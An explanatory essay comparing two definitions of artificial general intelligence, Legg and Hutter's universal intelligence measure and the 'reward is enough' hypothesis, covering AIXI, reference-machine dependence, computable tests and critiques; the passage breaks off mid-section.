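# Defining artificial general intelligence by success at many goals or by the maximising of one reward

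## What are the two definitions?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose intelligence is general rather than narrow. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would still be a formidable player. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

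Researchers disagree about what "general" requires, and their definitions fall into two groups. One defines general intelligence as success at many different goals in many different settings, and the other as maximising a single reward signal in a rich world. Both use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies systems that learn from reward and penalty. A game played for small change is enough to explain those terms.

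### The Two Coins Game

Shane Legg, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, and Marcus Hutter, then at the Australian National University, describe a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, a player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The game then repeats with two new coins.

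The player is the agent, the system that chooses actions. Everything else, including the coins and whatever tosses them and pays out, is the environment. Each guess is an action, and the sight of the settled coins is an observation. The reward is a single number at each step that measures how good the current situation is. Here it is either one dollar or nothing.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from its history. "Always guess one" is a policy, and no other does better with fair coins, because one head comes up half the time and each of the other two results comes up a quarter of the time. It earns 50 cents a round on average, or $50 over a hundred rounds. That expected total is the policy's value in this environment. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%. Over a hundred rounds, "always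 guess one" then earns $32 on average and "always guess two" earns $64, compared with $25 for "always guess two" with fair coins. A player who does not know which coins are on the table needs a policy that uses the history. The player can start by guessing one, count the heads, and switch to guessing two if heads prove much more common than tails. This policy earns a little less than the best possible in the early rounds, then does nearly as well as any policy could with either pair of coins.

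A goal is an outcome, or an ordering of outcomes, that sets the standard of success, and in this game the payout sets the goal. Legg and Hutter also considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have just one. A tester could instead explain the goal in words, but that requires an agent with a good command of language, which even a dog or a cat lacks. Animal trainers use treats instead, and reward serves the same purpose here. The agent's goal is always to get more reward, so in a narrow sense it never changes, but in a broad sense it is flexible because the tester decides what earns the reward. If the house began to pay for wrong guesses, the player would face a new task with the same fair coins, and "one" would be the worst guess. In Legg and Hutter's scheme this counts as a new environment, because the environment supplies the reward.

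### A common ancestor

Both camps draw on a definition by the computer scientist John McCarthy. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers with versions going back to the 1990s, McCarthy (2007) called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help a creature achieve its goals, such as physical strength or money. McCarthy answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that does not depend on human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

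Legg and Hutter list McCarthy's definition among those with "clear connections" to their own, but they arrived at theirs mainly through psychology. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Three features recurred: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts when goals and environments change. They combined these features into the many-goals definition, which treats intelligence as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

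The definition deliberately includes no list of faculties. Reasoning, planning and memory matter to Legg and Hutter only as means to success, and a machine might succeed through capacities that no human has. They then turned the definition into a formula, universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's value over all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight.

The single-reward definition comes from Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, a paper by four reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, who quote McCarthy's sentence as they set up the problem. They hypothesise that intelligence, along with the abilities that go with it, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". To subserve is to be of use as a means. A squirrel that does nothing but keep its hunger down must still find nuts, hide them and remember where they are,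 so perception, planning and memory all serve one end. (The agent here is only the squirrel's brain. Silver and colleagues count its body as part of the environment.)

"Reward is enough" accepts that general intelligence may be defined as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts, and notes that researchers sometimes formalise this with a set of environments, citing Legg and Hutter. It proposes instead to understand general intelligence as "maximising a singular reward in a single, complex environment". Under this proposal, the variety remains as subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing, which an animal has to manage within one life to do well on the single reward.

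McCarthy had written of several "goals" in one world, "the world". Legg and Hutter also included many goals but extended the definition to many worlds, whereas Silver and colleagues kept to one world and a single goal.

### Three claims about reward

Since all these writers speak of reward, it is easy to run together three claims that have little to do with one another.

Universal intelligence is a measure that assigns a number to an agent. A critic may object that nobody can compute the number, or that it ranks agents in the wrong order, but the measure is not a theory of how intelligence arises or of how to build an agent that scores well.

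The reward hypothesis is a claim about goals. Richard Sutton, one of the four DeepMind authors, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. One goal that no such number could capture would refute the hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The hypothesis is not about intelligence, and even a stupid agent can have a goal that fits it.

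The reward-is-enough hypothesis is a claim about abilities, and Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with the reward hypothesis. They claim that perception, language and the rest would arise even from rewards that no one designed to produce them, such as a reward for a clean kitchen, provided that earning the reward in a complex environment demands those abilities. This is much stronger than the unsurprising claim that a system given one point for every object it identifies correctly could get good at identifying objects.

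The reward hypothesis and the reward-is-enough hypothesis could each be true without the other. Every goal might be expressible as a reward, yet an agent that maximises one of those rewards in a rich world might still become a narrow specialist. Or some goals might not be expressible as rewards, but maximising a reward for something simple, such as satisfying hunger or keeping things clean, might still be enough to produce general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure depends on something like the reward hypothesis, but not on the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They remark that, with a little imagination, seemingly any game, problem or test fits their framework. If some goal did not fit, the measure would not count an agent's success at it.

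Sutton has come close to treating reward-is-enough as a definition rather than a hypothesis. Talking to Stephen José Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he repeated McCarthy's sentence, called reward a modern way to formulate a goal, and concluded that anyone with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

If researchers built a superb maximiser of reward, put it in a rich environment, and found that it managed without language or planning, that would count against the hypothesis but not against a definition of "intelligence" as maximising reward. One could only object that the definition fails to pick out what people care about when they use the word. It also matters what Sutton means by "general". If a general ability to maximise reward is an ability to maximise many different rewards in many different environments, then he has restated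 the many-goals definition.

### One definition or two?

There is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview that the two definitions may be one. Legg and Hutter also score their agents by reward. In any one environment, their agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can, and its success at many goals consists of the reward it collects across many environments.

Suppose a casino has a hundred games. Each day the owner picks one at random and pays all winnings in the same chips. We can describe the casino as a hundred environments, each with its own goal, or as one large environment that has one reward and varies from day to day. A visitor's expected winnings for the day are the same under both descriptions.

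Silver and colleagues say that universal frameworks of the kind Hutter developed give a theoretical and incomputable account of intelligence across all environments, while reinforcement learning gives a practical account of intelligence in a given environment. But "practical" and "theoretical" could describe two uses of the same idea. The definitions differ in substance only if some systems count as generally intelligent under one and not the other, and the wording of the definitions doesn't settle whether any do.

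### Outputs or agency

Both definitions also leave out how an agent chooses its actions. In the fair-coin example, two players might guess "one" every time. The first has watched the coins and worked out that one head is the most likely result. The second is a machine with a jammed key. They win the same amount of money.

Legg and Hutter could tell the two apart without looking inside them, by moving them to other games, where the machine would keep pressing its one key. They formally define an agent as just its policy, which they allow could belong to an algorithm or to a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. They say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. They also concede that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they set that kind of intelligence aside because it would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.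 Silver and colleagues decline to discuss the nature of the agent.

McCarthy was less willing to judge by results. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level, he wrote, by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and he did not think their results made up for that lack of understanding. His definition had been about the computational part of an ability. Neither later definition specifies which computations count.

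Looking inside the system would not settle everything either, because it is unclear what makes a goal the system's own and not just that of whoever built or tested it. For example, it is unclear whether a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees is trying to do so. According to Matuschak's notes *Rich Sutton*, Sutton discussed this case in a 2016 essay and borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises, among other things, the field's habit of modelling environments rather than agents, and proposes treating reinforcement learning as the scientific study of agents.

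Agency here means having goals of one's own and choosing actions because they serve those goals. A wide enough record of success is sufficient evidence of general intelligence if it is defined by outputs, but not if it is defined by agency, because two systems could then have the same record and only one of them be generally intelligent.

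## How is success at many goals turned into one measure?

Universal intelligence depends only on an agent's outputs, so in principle a tester could measure it by running the agent in every computable environment. Nobody could finish that test, but each part of the formula has an exact meaning. Most of the dispute over the measure concerns the choice of weights.

### Value in one environment

Expected total reward works as a measure of value when a game has a fixed number of rounds. If a game never ends, an agent that earns a cent a round and one that earns a dollar a round both collect an infinite total, so their totals don't show which is better. Even in a finite game, which agent is better may depend on when the game stops. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every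 round. The quick agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads 936 to 900 after 1,000.

Researchers usually deal with both problems by discounting, which shrinks a reward by a fixed percentage for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. An agent with this discount factor in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because any fixed planning horizon is too short for some task (five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess), and because they wanted one definition of intelligence, not a different one for each discount factor.

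They instead required that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1. The environment then determines how much early rewards count compared with late ones. For example, a hundred rounds of the Two Coins Game meet the requirement if each correct guess earns a reward of 0.01. With fair coins, the strategy "always guess one" then has a value of 0.5.

The requirement suits games better than the physical universe, which does not give rewards. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards, but for convenience they treat this system as part of the environment.

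### The range of environments

The set contains every computable environment that keeps rewards within the limit. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each of the environment's possible responses, so the responses can be random. For example, a very short program can calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though no program can predict the result of a toss.

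Legg and Hutter left out incomputable environments because nobody could test an agent in one on a computer, and because most of them have no structure for an agent to learn. The restriction would matter if the physical world contained incomputable processes, but Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that it does. Even if it did, they say, a computable approximation would be very accurate in a huge range of situations.

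### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that follow Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests implicitly rely on the same principle. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, because the simplest rule that fits is to add 2 each time. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits, giving 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58.

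Many environments fit what an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has observed so far, and it has to bet on some of them. Betting on the simplest can go badly wrong. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so an intelligent player learns to keep saying yes. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter do not want to count such luck as intelligence, so they need to weight environments so that an agent that bets on simple patterns does well on average.

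They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A typical random string of the same length has a very high K because no program much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. For an environment, K is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves.

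Each extra bit of K halves the weight, so an environment with complexity K has weight 2^(−K). Universal intelligence, for which Legg and Hutter use the Greek letter upsilon, is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the policy's value in that environment, and the sum is over every environment in the set. K is incomputable because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing which shorter candidates never finish running, and no general method can determine this.

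The measure weights each environment by its complexity, K, rather than its difficulty, so the hardest environments don't get the most weight. Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. An environment can have an elaborate structure, and so a high K, yet give the full reward whatever the agent does, which makes doing nothing a perfect policy. The weights depend on complexity because they are meant to credit agents for using Occam's razor correctly. The razor is a rule about what to believe, and an agent applies it to whole hypotheses about its environment, including parts that turn out not to affect reward.

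### Why Deep Blue scores so low

Deep Blue has a very high value in one environment, chess, and low values nearly everywhere else. Chess also has a small weight in the score. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. The learner takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue on their measure because it can pick up some regularity in almost every environment, while Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities in the simplest ones.

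Small improvements to the learner raise its score further. A learner that remembers its last two actions can do well in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", which the basic learner cannot do. A learner that estimates its next two rewards can also do well in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at once. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next step earns over five times as much as two rests. A learner that estimates only its next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

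By construction, no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000 and from which the measure derives. At every step, AIXI gives each computable environment a probability based on its simplicity and on how well it fits the history so far. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI because it depends on K, which is uncomputable, and even if K were known, the calculation would take far too long.

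AIXI starts with no particular knowledge of our world, so a top score does not make it the best agent for a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system does better on roads because its engineers built in knowledge of roads, but it would do worse than AIXI in almost any other environment.

### A worked example

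Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents. The specialist is perfect in C and poor elsewhere. The generalist is fairly good in A and B and mediocre in C. K depends on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, so the table gives the weights for two machines.

| Environment | Specialist earns | Generalist earns | K, first machine | Weight | K, second machine | Weight |
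|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 1/32 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 1/8 | 5 | 1/32 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Specialist's total** | | | | **0.069** | | **0.506** |
| **Generalist's total** | | | | **0.238** | | **0.238** |

On the first machine, the specialist gets 0.025 from A, 0.0125 from B and about 0.031 from C, for a total of 0.069. The generalist gets 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0125, for a total of 0.238. The agents are the same on the second machine, but the specialist now gets 0.5 from C alone, more than twice the generalist's total, which is still 0.238.

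A real machine could produce such a reversal. If C is chess and the second machine has the rules of chess built in, a very short program can start a game, while programs for A and B need more bits than on the first machine.

A theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter K. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so K changes by at most the length of that program. In the example, no K changes by more than 4 bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of 16. But the generalist led by a factor of only about 3.5 on the first machine, so this limit does not guarantee that it stays ahead on another. When the task is to predict a long sequence, a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, which matters less as the sequence grows. The effect on a comparison between two agents' scores does not shrink in this way.

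### Leike and Hutter's result

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could alter agents' relative scores, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, with a suitable machine, any computable policy can score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI can also score as close as we like to the minimum if the tester's machine differs from the one that defines AIXI's own probabilities.

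For example, we can build a reference machine on which the player with the jammed key, who always guesses "one", does about as well as any agent can. The machine gives an enormous weight to one environment, which behaves like an ordinary mixture of all the others as long as the agent presses "one". After any other action, this environment gives zero reward for ever, which Leike and Hutter call "going to hell". An agent that tries something else therefore loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

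An AIXI that took its probabilities from this machine would also press "one", and experience would not change that. While the agent obeys, the hellish environment and the ordinary mixture produce exactly the same observations, so it never gets evidence against the threat. If the construction makes the agent 99% sure that it is in the hellish environment, disobeying has an expected value of at most about 0.01, and the agent keeps pressing "one" as long as it expects to earn more than that by obeying. Leike and Hutter call the weights behind this behaviour a "dogmatic prior" because they can make the agent stick to any computable policy.

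They also undermined another defence of AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in some environment without doing worse in another. They proved that every policy meets this standard when the class of environments contains all computable ones, so it cannot distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action.

Extra exploration would help the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, each with a chance equal to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent will sometimes defy the threat and find out whether it is real. Exploration doesn't solve the tester's problem, because somebody still has to choose the weights for the score.

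Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived. Another of them makes every action equally good throughout the agent's lifetime, but only because its shortest program is longer than that lifetime. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a machine natural, so they have no accepted way to exclude the contrived ones. The proof therefore shows that the formula alone does not determine a ranking, but it does not show how much the ranking varies among machines that a reasonable tester might pick.

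### A test that computers can run

Legg and Veness (2011) looked for evidence on that point in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They built a computable test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Their method avoids computing K by generating programs at random, with a fair coin toss for each bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the chance. Short programs therefore turn up more often, in proportion to their weights, so the tester needs only a plain average of the agent's scores. The C-test, an older test made of letter sequences, measured complexity directly, which meant running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

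Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine and added an instruction that produces random symbols. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They threw out any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a round, since they could not wait to see whether it would ever stop. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

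They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chose its actions at random.
- Freq tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations.
- Q(0) was a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passed credit back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) adjusted its own learning rate as well.
- MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI, learned a model of its environment and planned by simulating possible futures.

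With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the scores rose in that order, from Random to MC-AIXI. In shorter trials, all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more elaborate model takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

Legg and Veness then varied the machine. They changed the number of symbols on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the computing limit. The results stayed qualitatively the same. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because all these machines are versions of BF. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. Legg and Veness acknowledge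 that they have only one data point, but take some hope from BF being the first machine they tried. They also judged the test partly by whether it ranked the agents in the order they expected, so the test can hardly settle disputes between people who expect different orders.

### Choosing the weights on purpose

If every set of weights favours something, a tester might as well choose weights that favour the world we live in. Goertzel (2010) takes this approach in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. His "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals in environments, using explicit probability distributions to weight the goals as well as the environments. A tester interested in household robots could give a large weight to washing dishes in a kitchen and almost none to washing dishes on the seabed. The measure still depends on the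 weights, but others can see them and dispute the choice.

Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version, which adjusts the result for the computing resources the agent used. Legg and Hutter had already rejected that idea. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They accept that efficiency matters to engineers but leave it out of their definition.

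Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, object on practical grounds that dividing an agent's reward by the computing time it uses can let "hyperactive" agents win simply by being fast. Suppose a careful agent earns a reward of 0.6 using 100 units of time, while another acts at random and earns 0.01 using one unit. The careful agent then scores 0.006 and the random one 0.01. They prefer to give each agent a fixed amount of computing time and count what it achieves in that time.

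They would draw the environments from games, which people find meaningful and computers can run quickly. They also split each trial into a learning phase, whose rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch, so it can explore freely without lowering its score, and it gains nothing by playing badly at first to look like a fast learner.

### Skill or the ability to acquire it

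These changes to the weights do not answer an objection that the AI researcher François Chollet raised in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With enough built-in knowledge or training, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be almost unable to handle a new one. It would count as intelligent under a measure based only on success. Chollet regards skill as the product of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Comparisons between systems therefore have to allow for what each system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks required it to generalise. If two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

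The generalist in the worked example might have scored 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 because a programmer who knew all three environments had written a routine for each. A second agent might start with no knowledge of them and reach 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 after a few minutes' practice. Υ would rank the programmed agent first under any weights because it scores higher in every environment, but Chollet's measure would favour the second agent because it learned quickly without prior knowledge.

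Legg and Hutter can answer part of this. Their measure covers infinitely many environments, and no programmer could write a separate routine for each. An agent that learns quickly also starts to collect rewards sooner, so learning from little data does raise its Υ score. Legg and Hutter make Chollet's point themselves about IQ tests, noting that a bundle of specialised programs might get a respectable score but be "next to useless" at anything else.

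The answer is incomplete because most of the weight falls on a limited number of simple environments. An agent prepared well enough for those could earn most of the score, and in the extreme case the agent could be a gigantic look-up table. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they care only about what an agent can do. Chollet wants to know how the agent would handle a task that neither it nor its programmers had prepared for. His objection is very strong for a test with a finite list of tasks, since developers can train on similar tasks.

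In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet's measure also doesn't solve the problem of weights, since he defines intelligence over a scope of tasks that someone has to choose. He recommends a human scope, with tests that assume roughly the knowledge humans start with.

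### Is anything truly general?

Some critics doubt that generality can be measured at all, often citing the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997). According to the theorem, all algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally, so an algorithm that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

There are eight strings of three binary digits. If all eight are equally likely, then after 0, 0 the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, and no method of prediction does better than chance. If instead the two simplest strings, 000 and 111, have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each, the next digit after 0, 0 is 0 three times out of four. A predictor that continues the pattern then does better than chance. Legg and Hutter likewise reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, while theirs are unequal.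 They concede that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but they know of none.

The reply works, but it depends entirely on the weights. An agent can be better than others in general only if some environments are weighted more heavily, and Leike and Hutter showed how much the comparison depends on which ones.

Majumdar (2026) generalises this point in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that "this system is an AGI" is incomplete, like "this town is to the north", unless we specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. To prove this, he takes a system that does well at one task and badly at another. With suitable pass marks, the system is general if we put all the probability on the first task, but not if we put it all on the second.

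Majumdar also argues that the label is fragile. If there is any task at which the system fails, mixing more of that task into the distribution can make the system fall below the required breadth. The proof does not support his claim that the necessary changes are arbitrarily small. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, the proof uses a change of more than 5%. A system that never failed under the original distribution would keep the label after any smaller change, and only a system already close to the limit could lose it through a tiny change.

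Generality can depend on a distribution without being arbitrary. In the worked example, the generalist scores between 0.4 and 0.6 for any weights that add up to 1, while the specialist can score anything from 0.1 to 1.0. A tester who doesn't know which tasks will matter therefore has a good reason to prefer the generalist, even without settling on one distribution. The comparison needs a limited list of tasks, because some computable environments give every agent zero reward. If all computable environments were included, every agent's worst result would be zero.

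In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose dropping generality as a goal. They argue that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is bad at chess compared with computers. They therefore object to definitions of AGI that take human tasks as the standard. They also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each. They would aim instead for systems that can learn to outdo humans at anything important.

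The argument from energy is not decisive against universal intelligence, which does not require an agent to be strong in every environment. Even random behaviour gets a score, and complex environments have such small weights that an agent can ignore nearly all of them and lose little of its score. A learner also does not have to divide its effort among tasks one by one, since what it learns in one may help in another. The argument does count against any definition of AGI that requires near-perfect performance in all environments.

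Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without those limits, but a score can measure only what a brain does within them.

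Legg and Hutter suspected in 2007 that humans might not score particularly well on a universal test, because so much of the brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses. Legg and Veness mention experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple table-based learning program in the same small, randomly generated environments. Those environments did not follow Legg and Hutter's weights, and Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. But if a test ranks people level with such a simple program, most of us would sooner doubt its choice of environments than conclude that the program has general intelligence.

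## Why would maximising one reward amount to general intelligence?

A tester who uses universal intelligence has to decide how much each of infinitely many environments should count. Silver and colleagues make do with one reward and one environment, as long as the environment is rich. They don't set out their argument in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. In a rich environment, an agent cannot collect the most reward possible without perception, memory, planning, social skill and many other abilities.
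2. An agent that maximises reward does collect the most possible, so it must have those abilities.
3. With them it can achieve a great variety of subgoals in changing circumstances, and that is general intelligence.

If maximising reward requires all those abilities, then an agent that maximises reward has them. But we can doubt whether an agent in the real world needs so many abilities to maximise a single reward, and whether the abilities it does need amount to general intelligence.

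### Squirrels and pebbles

Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel that is rewarded for keeping its hunger low. To do this, it needs perception, planning and memory, and also social skill, because it has to bluff about where its nuts are so that other animals don't steal them. Even picking up a nut takes skill, because nuts differ in shape, the wind blows, snow covers the ground, and the squirrel gets older and is sometimes hurt. If it were rewarded for avoiding pain, living longer or having more offspring instead, it would still need almost all the same abilities.

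Their other example is a reward with no obvious link to intelligence. An agent gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do well, it has to recognise pebbles, pick them up and find its way to beaches. To do better, it may have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machines, or found a company. If walking the beach brought in a thousand pebbles a day, a hired crew with trucks a million, and a quarry with stone-shaping machines a billion, an agent that kept to the beach would collect a millionth of what it could. Although the reward has nothing to do with engineering or persuasion, both help the agent get more pebbles, as they would help it get more of almost anything. Silver and colleagues therefore expect the choice of reward to matter little.

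The choice of reward does matter in some cases. An agent that got +1 for its first pebble and nothing afterwards could stop there with a perfect score. The argument needs a reward that keeps growing as the agent becomes more capable, and hunger is a doubtful case because eating enough satisfies it. Real squirrels live in the same natural world as people and stay fed without language or engineering. Silver and colleagues remark elsewhere that a large dataset of squirrels collecting nuts would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that truly maximised a squirrel's food presumably would build one. The squirrel example therefore shows that a simple goal can call for many abilities, but also that an animal can live well without coming near the maximum reward.

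One environment can stand in for many because it keeps changing around the agent. An animal that eats fruit may come to a new tree every day, and may also face a drought, an injury or an invasive species. Its life isn't divided into labelled tasks, so it has to carry over what it learns in one situation to the next. Silver and colleagues argue that such a world also demands learning, not just a stock of skills. Someone born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and ice, while someone born in Africa may need to know about lions and savannah, and one brain can't hold in advance everything that any possible life might require. This partly answers Chollet's worry that a system could succeed on built-in skill alone.

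### The problem and the method

Silver and colleagues point out that "reinforcement learning" can mean either a problem or the methods used to solve it, and they make a separate claim about each meaning.

According to the hypothesis, any agent that is good enough at maximising reward in a rich environment will show the abilities of intelligence, whatever method it uses to solve that problem. Engineers might have programmed it by hand, or it might run on algorithms that nobody has discovered yet.

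"Reward is Enough" conjectures that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice become good enough at maximising reward to show general intelligence, which would make reinforcement learning a complete route to AGI. The paper does not guarantee how much experience this would take, and it accepts that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. One example would be Leike and Hutter's "hell", where a single wrong action ends all reward for ever. The paper also does not claim that an agent can start with no knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it could learn about lions, so some knowledge must come from evolution or, in a machine, from the designer.

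The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. Before the pebble agent can open its quarry, it has to negotiate a lease, raise money and order machines, and none of this brings in extra pebbles for months. The best policy includes all those steps, but an agent that learned only from pebbles would have no sign that they were helping. Silver and colleagues reply that a good learner makes its own signals. It can learn to predict future reward from what it observes, so that it can recognise a signed lease as progress, or it can build a model of the world and plan with it. It can also watch people run quarries. They admit that learning from limited experience in complex worlds remains hard, but say they would rather tackle that problem than assume it away.

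### What AlphaZero showed

The main evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, studied each separately, and then struggled to combine them. AlphaZero had one reward, which stayed at 0 until the end of the game and was then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned all those parts at once. It found new opening sequences, used shapes that surprised experts, and played safe when it was ahead. When DeepMind applied the same algorithm to chess, it learned different abilities, such as keeping its pieces mobile and its king safe.

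AlphaZero's success at Go is good evidence that a single, very sparse reward can produce many coordinated skills that nobody specified separately. But these are all skills for playing a board game. AlphaZero did not learn to see, talk or deal with people, because Go requires none of that. Its success at several games shows that the learning algorithm is general, not that one agent would become general by living in one rich world. Silver and colleagues themselves call their examples "far narrower in scope" than the environments that animals face.

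Two of them, Silver and Sutton, later went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they wrote that agents of this kind never progressed from simulations, with their closed problems and precise rewards, to the open-ended problems of reality. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go perfectly with very little computation, but nobody has a simulator like that for running a quarry.

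In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, compares AlphaZero to a set of matchboxes that can learn hexapawn, a tiny game with six pawns, from a record of which moves led to wins. He thinks the two differ only in quantity. He may be right, but Silver and colleagues hypothesise that a large enough difference in quantity, in a rich enough world, would produce general intelligence, and the comparison doesn't show whether that is true.

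### Is the claim trivial?

Any behaviour maximises some reward. A rock maximises a reward for lying still, and an agent that speaks grammatically maximises a reward for grammatical sentences. If "reward is enough" meant only this, it would be true but uninformative.

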